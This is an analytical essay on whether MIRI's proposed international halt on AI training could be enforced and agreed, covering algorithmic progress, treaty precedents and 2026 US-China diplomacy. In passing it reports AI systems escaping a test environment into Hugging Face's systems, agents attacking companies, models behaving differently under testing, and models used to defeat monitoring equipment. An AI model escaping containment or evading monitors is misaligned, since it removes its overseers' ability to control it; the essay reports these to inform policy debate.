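As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. Scher and colleagues assume that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, based on a study of models released between 2012 and 2023.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about a factor of 6 a year, though its estimates range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. A month after the draft agreement, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reported a factor of between 16 and 60 for recent models and forecast about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

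Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, a hundred times the limit. If methods improve tenfold each year, the same model would take 10²⁵ operations after one year and 10²⁴, which is the limit, after two. At the same rate, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 after one year and 100 after two. Before the end of the third year it would fit on 16 chips, which nobody has to register.

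| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | Years until a 10²⁶ run needs only 10²⁴ | Years until a 10,000-chip job needs only 16 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 20 times | MIRI | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed limit would fail long before the end of the ten or twenty years that Bourgon hopes an agreement could last. *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. Lowering the limits helps only until dangerous runs shrink to that size.

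The halt therefore depends on the research ban. To preserve a hundredfold margin for ten years, the ban would have to hold improvement to a factor of about 1.6 a year, or about 1.26 for twenty years. If methods now improve tenfold a year, the twenty-year limit would require holding progress to a tenth of its present pace.

Two considerations suggest a large slowdown. The estimates mostly measure how little compute developers need to match abilities that some model already has. Anyone trying to build a superintelligence in violation of the halt would have to go beyond every existing model. Epoch AI also attributes much of the measured progress to better training data, including the outputs of larger models, and during a halt nobody could legally train larger models to generate such data.

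Some improvements also help large runs much more than small ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), ten years of better algorithms may have made training only about 20 times more efficient at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field as a whole. The limits in the draft are millions of times higher than 10¹⁶, and the gains appear to be much larger at that scale, so the lower figure is less reassuring than it sounds.

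Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested whether this makes limits on training pointless. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed about fourteen times as much reasoning text to match the score of models trained with ten times as much computing. Beyond a certain point, more reasoning stopped helping. Limits on training therefore still restrain what a model can do, though less tightly than the number of operations suggests. Ruiloba Portilla was more worried that cheap reasoning could supply training data for better models. The cost of running one standard set of tests was falling by a factor of about 73 a year.

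### Whether governments could stop the research

Satellites can detect the heat from a data centre, but not a researcher working on a new idea. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview many of these people, track where they work and place auditors in their organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

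Restricting research has partial precedents. American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Similar policies would probably stop most AI researchers, since they publish openly, need salaries and don't want to go to prison. Without conferences, funding or large experiments, progress would slow sharply.

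Research on new AI methods probably wouldn't stop under a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an alternative approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A similar discovery made in secret could use up much of the safety margin before anybody noticed. Inspectors might catch new methods in the training runs they monitor, but they wouldn't monitor runs below 10²² operations.

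A halt that governments adopted early and enforced seriously could plausibly last several years, because large projects need thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. I am much less confident that it could last twenty years.

 

That would require the research ban to work almost perfectly through several changes of government.

### What changed in 2026

Scher and colleagues claimed in late 2025 that their scheme would suffice "if implemented today". The more capable models of 2026 do not refute this claim, because a halt at that time would have prevented developers from training most of them. The higher estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress do weaken it somewhat. If the true rate was ten or twenty rather than three, the safety margin was thinner than they assumed, and the scheme depended more on its research ban.

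The sentence appears unchanged in the paper by Scher and colleagues that a conference published in July 2026, but it is much harder to defend as a claim about 2026. The draft agreement would let people keep using models that predate it, so each year of delay adds stronger models to those permitted. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after November 2025. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, a run at the upper limit would by then achieve what had taken 10 to 100 times as much computing when the team chose that limit.

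Scher and colleagues also warned that governments must act before anyone trains an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. If they act later, they would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, but the draft concentrates on training. In August 2025 the team did not think existing models were clearly capable of doing that much of the work. AI has since taken on a growing share of research at the leading companies. A state that wanted to cheat could use permitted models to do forbidden research, which makes the small number of human experts a weaker safeguard. Models that can break into well-defended computer systems could also help it defeat the monitoring equipment.

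A halt might still be enforceable. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, any one of several quick technical restrictions on data centres would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible, and developers might need at least a year to find a way around it. Governments could use that year to develop more robust restrictions. But the estimate assumes that AI is not rapidly speeding up AI research. If an agreement starts during such a period, the paper says, "all bets are off". A halt adopted now would need stricter controls on the use of AI than the 2025 draft contains.

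### Whether a treaty is too weak for the threat

The reviewer who compared the book's treaty to a homeowners' association resolution against a drug war thought that a treaty could not do what Yudkowsky and Soares ask of it. When a commenter under the review asked what could, the reviewer had no solution but named some measures on the scale of the threat. One was a world government that banned AI. Another was to confine everyone who knows how to build AI to something like a monastery without technology, and to hunt down those who refused. The reviewer said the world would have to accept the risk of nuclear war with China if either measure required it. The reviewer doubted that these measures would work, and suspected that any successful shutdown would have to make AI development unprofitable.

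A supporter can answer that the treaty is unlike a homeowners' association, which has no police, because the coalition would include the two strongest AI powers and would be prepared to destroy data centres. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing can restrain states that never sign. Another participant in the discussion argued that getting a few major powers to bomb any data centre they couldn't monitor would take far less effort than creating a world government. The draft would also remove much of the profit from illegal training, since a company could not openly sell the resulting model.

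This answer works well against a small state or a company, which would need chips from the coalition and could not resist an attack. It works less well if the cheater is the United States or China. Each could veto an inspection of its own sites, and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking the nuclear war that the reviewer had in mind. Scher and colleagues mention that both countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, but they left this possible remedy out of the draft. Without something like it, the halt would depend on each government believing that a secret superintelligence would kill its own citizens too. A government that came to think its scientists could control one would have a strong reason to cheat.

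## Whether governments could be brought to agree

The United States and China would have to want a halt before inspectors could enforce one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let others continue, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both governments would therefore have to stop and then make other countries stop, and the United States would have to give up its lead in AI.

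MIRI decided in 2023 that an international agreement was worth asking for, encouraged by the response to its first public warnings. Bourgon also points to earlier cases in which governments or scientists held back a dangerous technology.

### What made earlier agreements possible

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that between fifteen and twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But most of the countries that signed it had no nuclear weapons and agreed not to acquire them. The five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs, and the world's stockpile of warheads grew until the mid-1980s. MIRI wants the two leading AI powers to stop first, which is a much bigger sacrifice than most of the treaty's signatories made.

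The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles is a closer parallel. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that President Reagan was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, and that the film did a lot to persuade him to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan did write in his diary that it had depressed him. But he saw it in 1983, and Gorbachev took power only in 1985. The struggling Soviet economy gave Gorbachev his own reasons to cut military spending. A treaty needed willing leaders on both sides at the same time. The one they signed lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

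The Cuban missile crisis is the best precedent for quick action. Within ten months of its end in October 1962, the two superpowers had set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. They moved so fast partly because their diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, which supports MIRI's argument for doing the groundwork before a crisis. But the ban covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance, and both went on testing underground and building bombs.

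Bourgon admits that governments had an easier decision about nuclear weapons, because everyone had seen two cities destroyed, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. There was also no money to be made from the technology, apart from nuclear power. Yudkowsky made this second point in a passage that a commenter quoted under Soares's 2022 post *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. He wrote that nuclear bombs did not "produce streams of gold" and then ignite the atmosphere if somebody turned the stream up past a point that nobody could know in advance.

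Chemical weapons had little commercial value either. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and governments banned its use in 1925, but they did not agree to ban the weapons themselves until 1993. By then most generals considered gas unreliable, and they had better weapons. Chemical companies supported the ban because it left their ordinary business alone. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining the 1993 convention in 2013.

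Bourgon's third example is the taboo on altering the human germline. He said that tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it and hardly any try. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The example is encouraging because the taboo works without a worldwide treaty or much surveillance. But scientists lose little by obeying it, since parents can usually avoid passing on a serious disease by screening embryos, and no army or large industry is seeking the technology.

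Bourgon described this as a taboo around recombinant DNA research, but that research is a different and less hopeful case. In 1974, biologists paused some experiments that combined the DNA of different species. The next year they replaced the pause with safety rules, and genetic engineering grew into a large industry.

Governments have occasionally restricted something valuable. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bourgon, suggested nuclear power as an example, and Bourgon agreed, though he considers the result a tragedy. But countries restricted nuclear power one by one, they had coal and gas to burn instead, and France and China kept building reactors. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Refrigerator makers and many others relied on these chemicals, but manufacturers could develop substitutes. MIRI's draft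 agreement offers a partial substitute too, since it would let people keep using existing AI models, but investors who have paid for much better ones would still lose a great deal of money.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a government can sign a treaty and secretly violate it. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian medical research. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

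The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and weapons research looks much like vaccine research. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, although the United States had ended its programme in 1969. MIRI's draft treaty provides for inspectors, but research on better AI training methods would be about as easy to hide from them as the Soviet weapons work at Biopreparat was. A government could also sign, as the Soviet Union did, without believing that the forbidden technology was too dangerous to have.

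| Technology | Harm people had seen | Number of producers | Commercial value | Ease of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Two destroyed cities | Few | Almost none, apart from power | Good for tests and large plants |
| Chemical weapons | Gas attacks in the First World War | Many possible | Low for the weapons | Fair, with inspectors |
| Germline editing | Very little | Tens of thousands of people could do it | Low | Poor |
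| Biological weapons | Little in modern war | Many possible | Almost none | Very poor |
| Superintelligence | None, though weaker AI has attacked real systems | Few chip makers, but many researchers | Enormous | Good for large data centres, poor for research |

AI's one real advantage is that a halt would be easier to enforce. Bourgon argues that it should be easier to stop somebody from building a huge data centre than from enriching uranium, because uranium is "just rocks in the ground", whereas very few companies can make AI chips. But this gives governments no reason to want a halt. Visible harm and commercial value do affect whether they want one, and AI compares badly on both with almost everything in the table, since leaders would have to give up a very profitable technology to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

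### Opinion

A halt is popular in surveys. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable, while only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. But respondents could agree without giving anything up, and support might well fall if a halt hurt their pensions or brought Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

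People in the AI industry began to speak more openly in the summer of 2026. In August, the Future of Life Institute told its subscribers that more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for the option of a slowdown that summer. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views within a week.

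Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, could not explain why this resignation drew so much attention. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google over similar fears in 2023, and several less famous researchers had since left OpenAI and Anthropic. Smith wondered whether the cause was a recent AI breakthrough in mathematics, the attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face that July, or a general sense that AI had become much cleverer. Barack Obama was soon urging Democrats to pay attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended the company's intentions but agreed with Coxon about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

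Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed with him. Amodei wanted AI to improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, which is much less than MIRI wants. But company heads had rarely argued publicly that their own industry was moving too fast.

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes how leaders took up the subject at the United Nations later that month. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that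 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control by international bodies. The main obstacle was therefore the United States, one of the two governments whose participation MIRI's plan requires.

### Chinese statements

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects encouraging remarks by Chinese officials and scientists. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. In September the committee that sets China's AI standards listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models and warned that the technology was starting to accelerate its own development. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that humanity must be able to press "the stop button at critical moments", which sounds a lot like MIRI's off switch.

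The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, also found mounting evidence that Chinese scientists and policymakers shared the concern about extreme risks. But the officials MIRI quotes want rules, warning systems and a larger role for the United Nations, and none of them proposes to stop developing more capable AI. Yi Zeng, the scientist in the memo who comes closest to MIRI's view, signed a call for a pause in 2023, but he does not make government policy.

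A collection of promising statements also leaves out the unpromising ones. Before the leaders of the two countries met in September 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported. They expected more American restrictions and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. A government that holds this view will look for a trick in any American proposal to stop. Even if Beijing signed a treaty in good faith, *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* gives many reasons in China's political economy why the treaty's mechanisms might not work there.

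### Promises

According to Fudan University, the US and Chinese governments first agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, when Xi met President Biden in San Francisco, and their officials held one round of talks in Geneva the next May. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026.

In September the United States and China went further and promised a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to reveal. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the dialogue's name doesn't indicate whether he fears superintelligence in MIRI's sense.) The next meeting, in Shenzhen, was also supposed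 to cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global rules for AI at the same summit, while Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. It adds that China's official account mentions no specific safety mechanism.

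In his May 2026 interview, Bourgon called for talks as a first step and regretted that the two governments had no good official dialogue. He hoped they would begin with small agreements that were easy to check, such as keeping models with dangerous hacking abilities from public release. Later they could tell each other about large training runs in advance, and eventually they might be ready for something like MIRI's treaty. Six months after the interview, they had a dialogue and a promised hotline but had taken none of the later steps. Bourgon doubted that they had ten or twenty years to take those steps slowly.

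Officials may also fail to carry out their leaders' promises. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that cooperation requires agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. Without them, agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The United States replaces many of its senior officials whenever the presidency changes hands, which makes it harder to follow through on an agreement.

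Companies have made promises too. In September 2026 the leading American developers signed a voluntary White House accord with Trump that does not limit how capable their models may become. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training had resumed without live internet access. A company can therefore stop its most valuable work at short notice and survive, which sceptics of a halt might have doubted. But OpenAI stopped to repair its containment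 and intended to carry on afterwards.

Companies that wanted to stop together would run into competition law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it supports MIRI's view that governments have to impose a halt, since companies that stop because the law orders them to are not conspiring.

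### Binding acts

No government has set a binding limit on how capable an AI may be. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar came closest to proposing one in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain listed warning signs, and pause the development of advanced AI. When Smith wrote about the draft, it included a penalty of twenty years in prison for people who worked on the technology. Congress has not passed the bill, and an American law could not stop China from developing such systems.

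The SAFE AI Act is a milder proposal with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow, a limit which officials might later tighten. But the act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take eighteen months to start, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

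Congress has moved quickly by its own standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of advanced AI, in July 2026, seven weeks after publishing a draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this pace astounding. By December the bill had not become law, and its revised version set no binding federal safety standards. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a wider pattern in which members of Congress introduce many AI bills and enact very few.

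Governments have been more willing to act when they want to win. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. European leaders are trying to catch up with both countries, and the European Commission plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that will cost about €30 billion. As more governments make such investments, more of them have something to lose from a halt.

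### Soares's prediction about warning shots

In 2022, Soares predicted that an early AI accident would change little. He argued that governments had faced an easier choice over gain-of-function research after COVID-19, because they funded much of the research themselves and only a few scientists wanted to do it, whereas enormous economic forces push AI forward. He asked anyone who expected governments to do better next time to explain why the "voices of reason" would be so much louder in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

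Some of his readers thought he had drawn too much from one example. A commenter listed cases of governments acting firmly, sometimes before anything had gone wrong: the response to the 9/11 attacks, the Y2K computer repairs, the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991, and the tracking of asteroids. The commenter thought governments respond better when the harm is sudden, when it could affect the decision-makers themselves, and when somebody has a response ready. Another reader had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and had found it easy to influence.

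Soares's example now looks weaker. In May 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until new rules were ready. The order is far from the worldwide ban Soares had in mind and came five years after the pandemic began, but it suggests that a disaster can change policy after a long delay.

The events of 2026 test this more directly. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards in how people in Washington talked about AI, especially Trump officials who had dismissed such risks for months. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Mythos frightened them into opening the dialogue with China. The officials were reacting to what Mythos could do,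 since it hadn't escaped or hurt anyone at that point.

Then in July an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026) reported that members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days. In a statement from Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin cited the escape as a reason to support the FRONTIER Act. The escape can't have caused that bill, because its sponsors had been working on it for weeks, but it probably gave them a better argument.

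Small incidents that killed nobody helped produce bills, summit agreements and speeches at the United Nations, so Soares was wrong if he meant that governments would hardly react. He has been right so far if he meant that they would not do what is needed to prevent a catastrophe. A member of Congress who reads about an escaped AI and proposes more reporting by companies has reacted to the warning, but has not come much closer to supporting a halt.

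The incidents also gave some officials a reason to go faster. Bessent argued for keeping ahead of China by pointing to Chinese models that hackers were already using. Anyone who learns that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous may conclude that nobody should build it, or that their own side should build it first. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* makes a related point about individuals. Its author was alarmed when a computer first talked, but only because of years already spent thinking about what such a moment would mean. This supports MIRI's decision to spend its money on explaining the danger before an accident, so that frightened officials draw the conclusion MIRI hopes for.

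A much worse accident might still bring governments closer to agreement. No AI incident has caused anywhere near the millions of deaths that COVID-19 did, so governments had only small warnings to respond to in 2026. But MIRI can't count on a larger warning, because an AI capable of causing a disaster on that scale might also be capable of killing everyone.

### The odds of an agreement

Numerical forecasts in this debate mostly concern easier questions than whether the United States and China will agree to a halt. Under Soares's post, one commenter suggested a figure of about 10% for the view that governments might behave sensibly about AI, especially after a warning shot. Another cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. After more than a thousand employees asked for a slowdown option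 in 2026, 7% looks much too low. Forecasters can clearly underestimate how fast opinion will change, but this forecast was about researchers' opinions rather than treaties.

A rough calculation puts the chance of an adequate agreement at about 3%. It assumes a one in three chance that something frightens both governments badly within the next five years, a one in four chance that they then respond with joint limits instead of a faster race, and a one in three chance that those limits are strict enough and come soon enough. If each step had an even chance, the result would be about 12%. These are guesses, and a president who changed his mind could make them obsolete in a week. Bourgon thinks Trump might do that, since he likes making deals and has reversed himself before.

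Even ordinary reforms take a long time. A commenter with policy experience told Soares's readers that activists normally allow six to ten years for a significant law, and that an eight-year campaign costing $100 million helped win Medicare the right to negotiate drug prices. MIRI has campaigned for about three years and wants something much larger from two rival governments. Other organisations are campaigning too, and AI now frightens people in a way that drug prices never did. Even so, the earlier example's 10% chance of an adequate agreement in time seems generous.

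That matters for MIRI's ranking of the two routes. If the other invented numbers in that example stay the same, the treaty route is more likely to work than alignment without a halt only if the chance of an agreement is above about 7%. At 3%, alignment without a halt has a 2% chance of working, and the treaty route has just under 1%.

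## Whether the two problems differ enough for different verdicts

If an agreement has only a 3% chance, MIRI's ranking of the two routes looks wrong. Its leaders may expect more of governments, or less of researchers, than that calculation assumes. They would still need to point to a difference between the tasks themselves that makes one more promising than the other when both are nearly impossible.

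### Second chances

Diplomats can restart talks between the United States and China if they collapse, but MIRI expects nobody to be left to try again if a superintelligence turns out to have the wrong goals. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that MIRI doesn't know how to "one-shot a treaty", and that nobody has to, because treaties result from long and complicated negotiations.

The argument that only treaty advocates can try again after a failure compares an early stage of the treaty route with the last stage of the alignment route. Alignment researchers can also try again when a theory fails on paper or in an experiment, and they have done so for twenty years. The treaty route has its own point of no return, because inspectors don't get a second chance if a secret project builds a superintelligence before they stop it.

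Some of the difference remains, because a secret project takes time and inspectors can catch it at any point before it finishes. If a project needs two years and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it each month, they have about a 92% chance of finding it before it finishes. Researchers who switch on a superintelligence don't get repeated chances. But the halt fails if even one project succeeds. If one such project started every two years, there would be ten in twenty years, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 56%.

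A stricter treaty would give inspectors more time. Scher and colleagues write that if governments dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal instead lets the chips keep running existing models, as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept. A country could therefore break out much faster, and suspicion alone might end the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of tearing up the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

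Treaty negotiators can't retry indefinitely, because AI companies keep improving their models during the talks. But a treaty offers slightly more room for second chances than alignment research does, mainly because governments that discover a violation can still respond to it. This advantage is too small to explain why alignment research would be nearly hopeless and treaty advocacy worth most of MIRI's budget.

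### Experience

Governments have negotiated many arms-control treaties, while nobody has aligned a superintelligence. But nobody has had a superintelligence to align, so the lack of success is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems.

Experience with earlier treaties does help with enforcement. Bourgon said that MIRI's team took short-notice inspections from the START treaties on nuclear weapons, and declared and monitored sites from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Alignment researchers have less to copy. Engineers know a great deal about making bridges and aircraft safe, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, may behave differently when it is being tested.

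The precedents are least helpful on money, since no treaty has banned a technology as commercially valuable as AI. Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that economic forces are weaker than people think. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year in that period.

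These cases show that a technology can be very valuable and still go undeveloped for years. They are weaker evidence that governments could stop an industry that already exists. The people who would have benefited from a strep vaccine were scattered, and most didn't know they were missing anything, whereas AI companies know what a halt would cost them and can pay lobbyists to oppose it.

Grace's better argument is that a machine that kills its owner has no commercial value to the owner. Bourgon made the same point when he told Clearer Thinking that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control". If leaders believed this, they would have little reason to want a superintelligence. But they would still want the profits from every model short of superintelligence, and nobody knows which model will be the last safe one.

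Experience with treaties is therefore good evidence that governments could verify a halt they had agreed to, but hardly any evidence that they would agree to one. In the formula for the chance of survival, it raises *h*, the chance that a treaty holds, but barely changes *s*, the chance that governments sign one.

### What past effort shows

MIRI worked on alignment for years and was disappointed, while hardly anybody had campaigned for a halt until 2023. The campaign for a halt has had less time to fail, so the fact that it hasn't failed yet doesn't show that it has better odds.

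Suppose, with invented numbers again, that researchers start out unsure whether each attempt at alignment has a 5% or a 1% chance of success, and think the two equally likely. Their average estimate is 3%. After twenty failures, they should think the lower figure about 70% likely, which brings the average down to about 2.2%. The failures are evidence, but they lower the original estimate by only about a quarter. Someone who initially gave an untried campaign a 1% chance should still give it 1%, which is less than the 2.2% for another attempt at alignment.

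The untried option does have a wider range of possible values. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the public is ready to listen. If it is, a campaign has a 10% chance of success each year, and if it isn't, the campaign is useless. The overall chance of success in the first year is 1%, the same as for a campaign known to have a 1% chance. The wider range is worth something only to people who can learn from early results, because they can spend more if the results are good and stop before they have lost much if the results are bad.

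This is a sound argument for running a small campaign and seeing what happens. MIRI did something like this in 2023, when it noticed how well Yudkowsky's TIME article had done and expanded its public work. But the argument doesn't show that campaigning is more likely to succeed than research. People have now campaigned for a halt for three years, and this has not yet produced a binding limit anywhere.

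Alignment's long record of disappointment may also reflect the kind of research people were doing. According to *AI pause will likely backfire*, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to study before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, so they worked on theory and philosophy and ran the occasional toy experiment. If so, MIRI's early failures are weak evidence about what researchers can do with today's models. The essay uses the same history to argue against a halt, calling those years the last "pause" and their alignment research "pretty bad". But a halt under MIRI's draft would not recreate those conditions, because researchers could keep studying existing models, though not stronger ones.

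### Persuasion and discovery

World leaders could agree to a halt tomorrow if they wanted to. A treaty requires people to change their minds about something that others already understand, whereas nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and finding out may be far beyond present-day researchers.

Of the four differences, this one helps MIRI most. It lets MIRI argue that determined governments could bring about a halt but could not solve alignment quickly. MIRI also has some evidence that people are open to persuasion. Bourgon said that when he tells policymakers in Washington that AI companies plan to have AI solve the safety problems while they race, many reply that it sounds crazy. Grace never had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, including many Uber drivers. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough to get a decent slowdown,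 though she admitted she had little evidence. Amodei, Altman and Musk have since called for a slowdown, but frontier training continues.

A discovery in alignment research has advantages of its own. One group can make it, and nobody has to make it again, though the group would still have to get AI companies to use it. Campaigners for a halt have to convince two rival governments at the same time, against paid opposition, and convince them again whenever the leaders change. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to another proposed agreement between the United States and China, noting that presidents change and public support for a pause may fade.

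Governments would also have to be convinced of a quite strong claim. Grace illustrated this with a simple game. Two countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and a country that builds one loses 1 unit. If only one country builds and the world survives, it takes 10 units from the other. But if either country builds, the AI might destroy everything, in which case each country loses 10 units.

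Grace set the chance of disaster at 50%. A country that builds alone then loses 1 unit on average, so it does better to hold back if its rival does. If the rival builds, the country loses 6 units on average by building too and 10 by holding back. Each country therefore wants to copy the other. The same payoffs with other chances of disaster give these results:

| Chance that building ends in disaster | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
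| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

If leaders count extinction as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%, while the 90% threshold doesn't move.

Grace says her payoffs are invented, but the pattern matters for MIRI. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. In this game, a government that believes the risk is 10% holds back only if it thinks extinction would be far worse than losing the race and also trusts its rival to hold back. A government that shared MIRI's own estimate of more than 90% would hold back whatever its rival did. MIRI's campaign is therefore much easier to win if it can persuade leaders of its full view, which most AI experts reject, than if it persuades them only that the risk is unacceptable.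 Inspections matter most when each government will stop only if it can see that the other has stopped.

The difference between persuasion and discovery mostly concerns what is possible. It doesn't show that two governments are more likely to be persuaded in time than researchers are to make the discovery. The treaty route also eventually needs a discovery, unless somebody finds another safe way to end the halt.

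### Careless institutions

MIRI is pessimistic about alignment partly because it doubts the people and institutions that would have to manage it. A halt would need governments to be careful for decades.

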